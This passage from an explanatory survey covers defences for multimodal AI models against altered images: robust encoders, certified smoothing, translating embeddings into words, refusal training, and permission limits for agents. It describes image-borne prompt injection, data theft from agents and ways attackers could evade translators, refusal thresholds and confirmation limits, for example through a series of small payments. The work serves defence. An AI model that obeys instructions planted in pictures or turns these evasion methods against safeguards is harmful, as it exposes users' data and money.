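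Later work has tried to improve the trade-off. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues for using text to guide the training again, with better descriptions than TeCoA's class names. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on altered pictures from the start, with huge numbers of images and captions, and trained LLaVA to work with them. Under strong attacks, this raised captioning scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7%, compared with encoders tied to CLIP. Training the rest of the model on altered pictures too gave a smaller further gain. The same training with ordinary CLIP made the model worse on both altered and unaltered pictures. Developers who want the full benefit therefore have to replace the encoder and retrain the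 language model to use it.

### What a guarantee covers

Adversarial training offers no proof, because a stronger search may find alterations that the training missed. Certified methods do offer one. The best known is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, labels each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

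R = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The system has to estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

An adaptive attacker cannot defeat this defence inside the radius, because the proof covers every change there. But the radius is often small. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 0.58. Changing all of ImageBind's 150,528 input values by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, produces a change of length about 1.52, which is already outside that radius. Changing them all by 16/255 produces a length of about 24. More noise would extend the radius but hide more of the picture.

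A larger radius would not rule out matches between very different pictures either, because the guarantee covers only pictures near x. The toy encoder a + b, for example, turns three pixel values (a, b, c) into one number. Changing each value by at most 0.01 moves the embedding by at most 0.02, so the encoder is very stable. Yet two very different pictures, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.9), both have the embedding 0.8. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would be perfectly stable, but every picture would match every other. If a harmless-looking picture already gets a harmful picture's label, smoothing may guarantee that nearby pictures get the same wrong label.

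Attackers also need only a picture that looks harmless, not one close to a particular photograph. They can shift it, recolour it or repaint part of it, which changes the pixels far more than any certified radius allows. Zhang and colleagues add that certification applies to a particular classification task, whereas an embedding serves many tasks, including some its developers never planned for. They know of no measure of distance between pictures that captures similarity of meaning for every task, and of no multi-modal embedding in use that is certified.

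### Translating embeddings into words

Software can also translate embeddings and internal states into words for a reviewer. One simple method takes the model's internal state for a visual token, preferably from a later layer, and lists the words the model's output layer would assign to it. Another searches for a text whose embedding is closest to the one in question.

A translation would expose an exact match, as would the model's own description of the picture. The images in *Con Instruction* might be especially easy to catch. Geng and colleagues made the images' visual tokens resemble the words of an instruction, so listing the word nearest to each token could reveal the instruction.

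An adaptive attacker would search for an input that fools the translator as well as the model. If the match is only approximate, or the attack aims at the model's output, an input may be able to make the model misbehave while its translation still agrees with what a person sees. The translator takes its input from the encoder, and attackers have fooled many components that do. The outcome would depend on how closely the translation follows the information the model actually uses, which no test described here has measured.

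Making encoders more robust may make their embeddings easier to translate. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to withstand small changes to its input and found that they could then reconstruct the input text from its embedding more accurately. Similarly, with robust image encoders, searches for matching pictures recover the original subject. Neither result involves an attacker trying to mislead the translator.

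### Teaching a model to refuse harmful images

Safety training takes a different approach, because it accepts that x may match a harmful picture and teaches the model to refuse both.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, studied why models refuse harmful images less often than harmful text. They compared a model's internal states for typed requests that it refused with those for harmless ones, and so found a direction d along which the two kinds differ. An input x with internal state e(x) gets the position

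s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d,

where μ is the average state for harmless inputs with images. Above a threshold τ, the model tends to refuse. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful typed requests were above the threshold for text, but only 43% of harmful requests with images were above the threshold for images.

But the refusal mechanism still worked for images. When the researchers pushed the four models' internal states for harmless image inputs along d, the models refused 68% to 92% of those inputs. Pushes of the same size in other directions produced refusals at most 18% of the time. MMAligner therefore trains the model to place harmful image inputs just above the threshold while leaving harmless ones where they were. This training needed only 200 pairs of typed and illustrated requests.

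On new requests from the same collection, the average refusal rate rose from 38% to nearly 100%, and scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than two points on average. On a separate collection of everyday situations, refusals rose from 24% to 75%, so part of the improvement depends on the kind of request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole method. Directly changing the model's internal states produced harmful answers in up to 30% of cases, but someone who can only upload a picture cannot do that. Altering the picture, with a budget of 8/255, succeeded at most 5% of the time, but this result is too weak to show that the training would withstand a serious attempt. The search for alterations ran for only 10 steps, compared with 1,000 for the attacks on token masking and 3,000 for those on the VAE. It was also designed only to lower s(x), not to produce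 a harmful answer. Every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per model.

The main test collections contain openly harmful images and text drawn in images, not embedding matches. Refusal training also does not prevent false descriptions. If a model misreads a picture of a blue kettle as a red one, there is nothing harmful to trigger a refusal.

### Limits that do not depend on the picture

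Unlike these defences, permission limits do not depend on correctly judging the picture or the model's response to it. Suppose that the software around an agent carries out an action only if it belongs to a permitted set A. An altered picture may change which action the model outputs, but it cannot change A. Even an attacker who knows the rule and achieves a perfect match can cause nothing worse than the most damaging action in A.

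Zhang and colleagues call it a core security principle that any third-party content may be hostile. Adding this warning to the agent's instructions is not enough, because the same model also processes the picture and may still obey instructions in it. A stronger design separates reading from deciding. For example, one model, which cannot act, reads a receipt and returns only an amount and a date. Other software, which never receives the picture, decides what to do with them. An altered receipt could then produce a wrong amount, but it could not add a step such as sending an email. The protection is weaker if the first model can return free text, because that text could contain an instruction.

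This design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. An agent that browses the web often has to read a page before deciding what to do next, so it cannot separate the two.

Developers can instead reduce an agent's permissions once it has opened outside content. The agent might still be allowed to search and summarise, but not to run programs, change its own settings or send private data elsewhere. A rule like this would have blocked the theft of calendar data through Gemini CLI and the overwriting of OpenClaw's settings file. It would also block legitimate work, such as reading an emailed invoice and forwarding it to an accountant. A web agent opens outside content almost immediately, so it would have reduced permissions most of the time.

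Asking the user to confirm payments, deletions and messages keeps more of these tasks possible. Users can recognise that a calendar should not go to a stranger, even if they don't know how a model interprets a picture. The confirmation has to show the actual recipient, amount or file, taken from the action itself, because the attack may also affect the agent's summary. For a purchase, it should also show the product as the seller lists it, so that the user can notice an error such as a kettle in the wrong colour.

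At ten seconds each, 40 confirmation requests a day would take nearly seven minutes, and many users would soon approve them without reading. Developers can reserve confirmation for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, for example by making a series of small payments.

No permission rule can stop an agent from giving its user false information, because the agent's purpose is to answer the user. If an altered photograph makes the agent report that a damaged part is intact, the user may act on that report even though no software has broken a permission rule.
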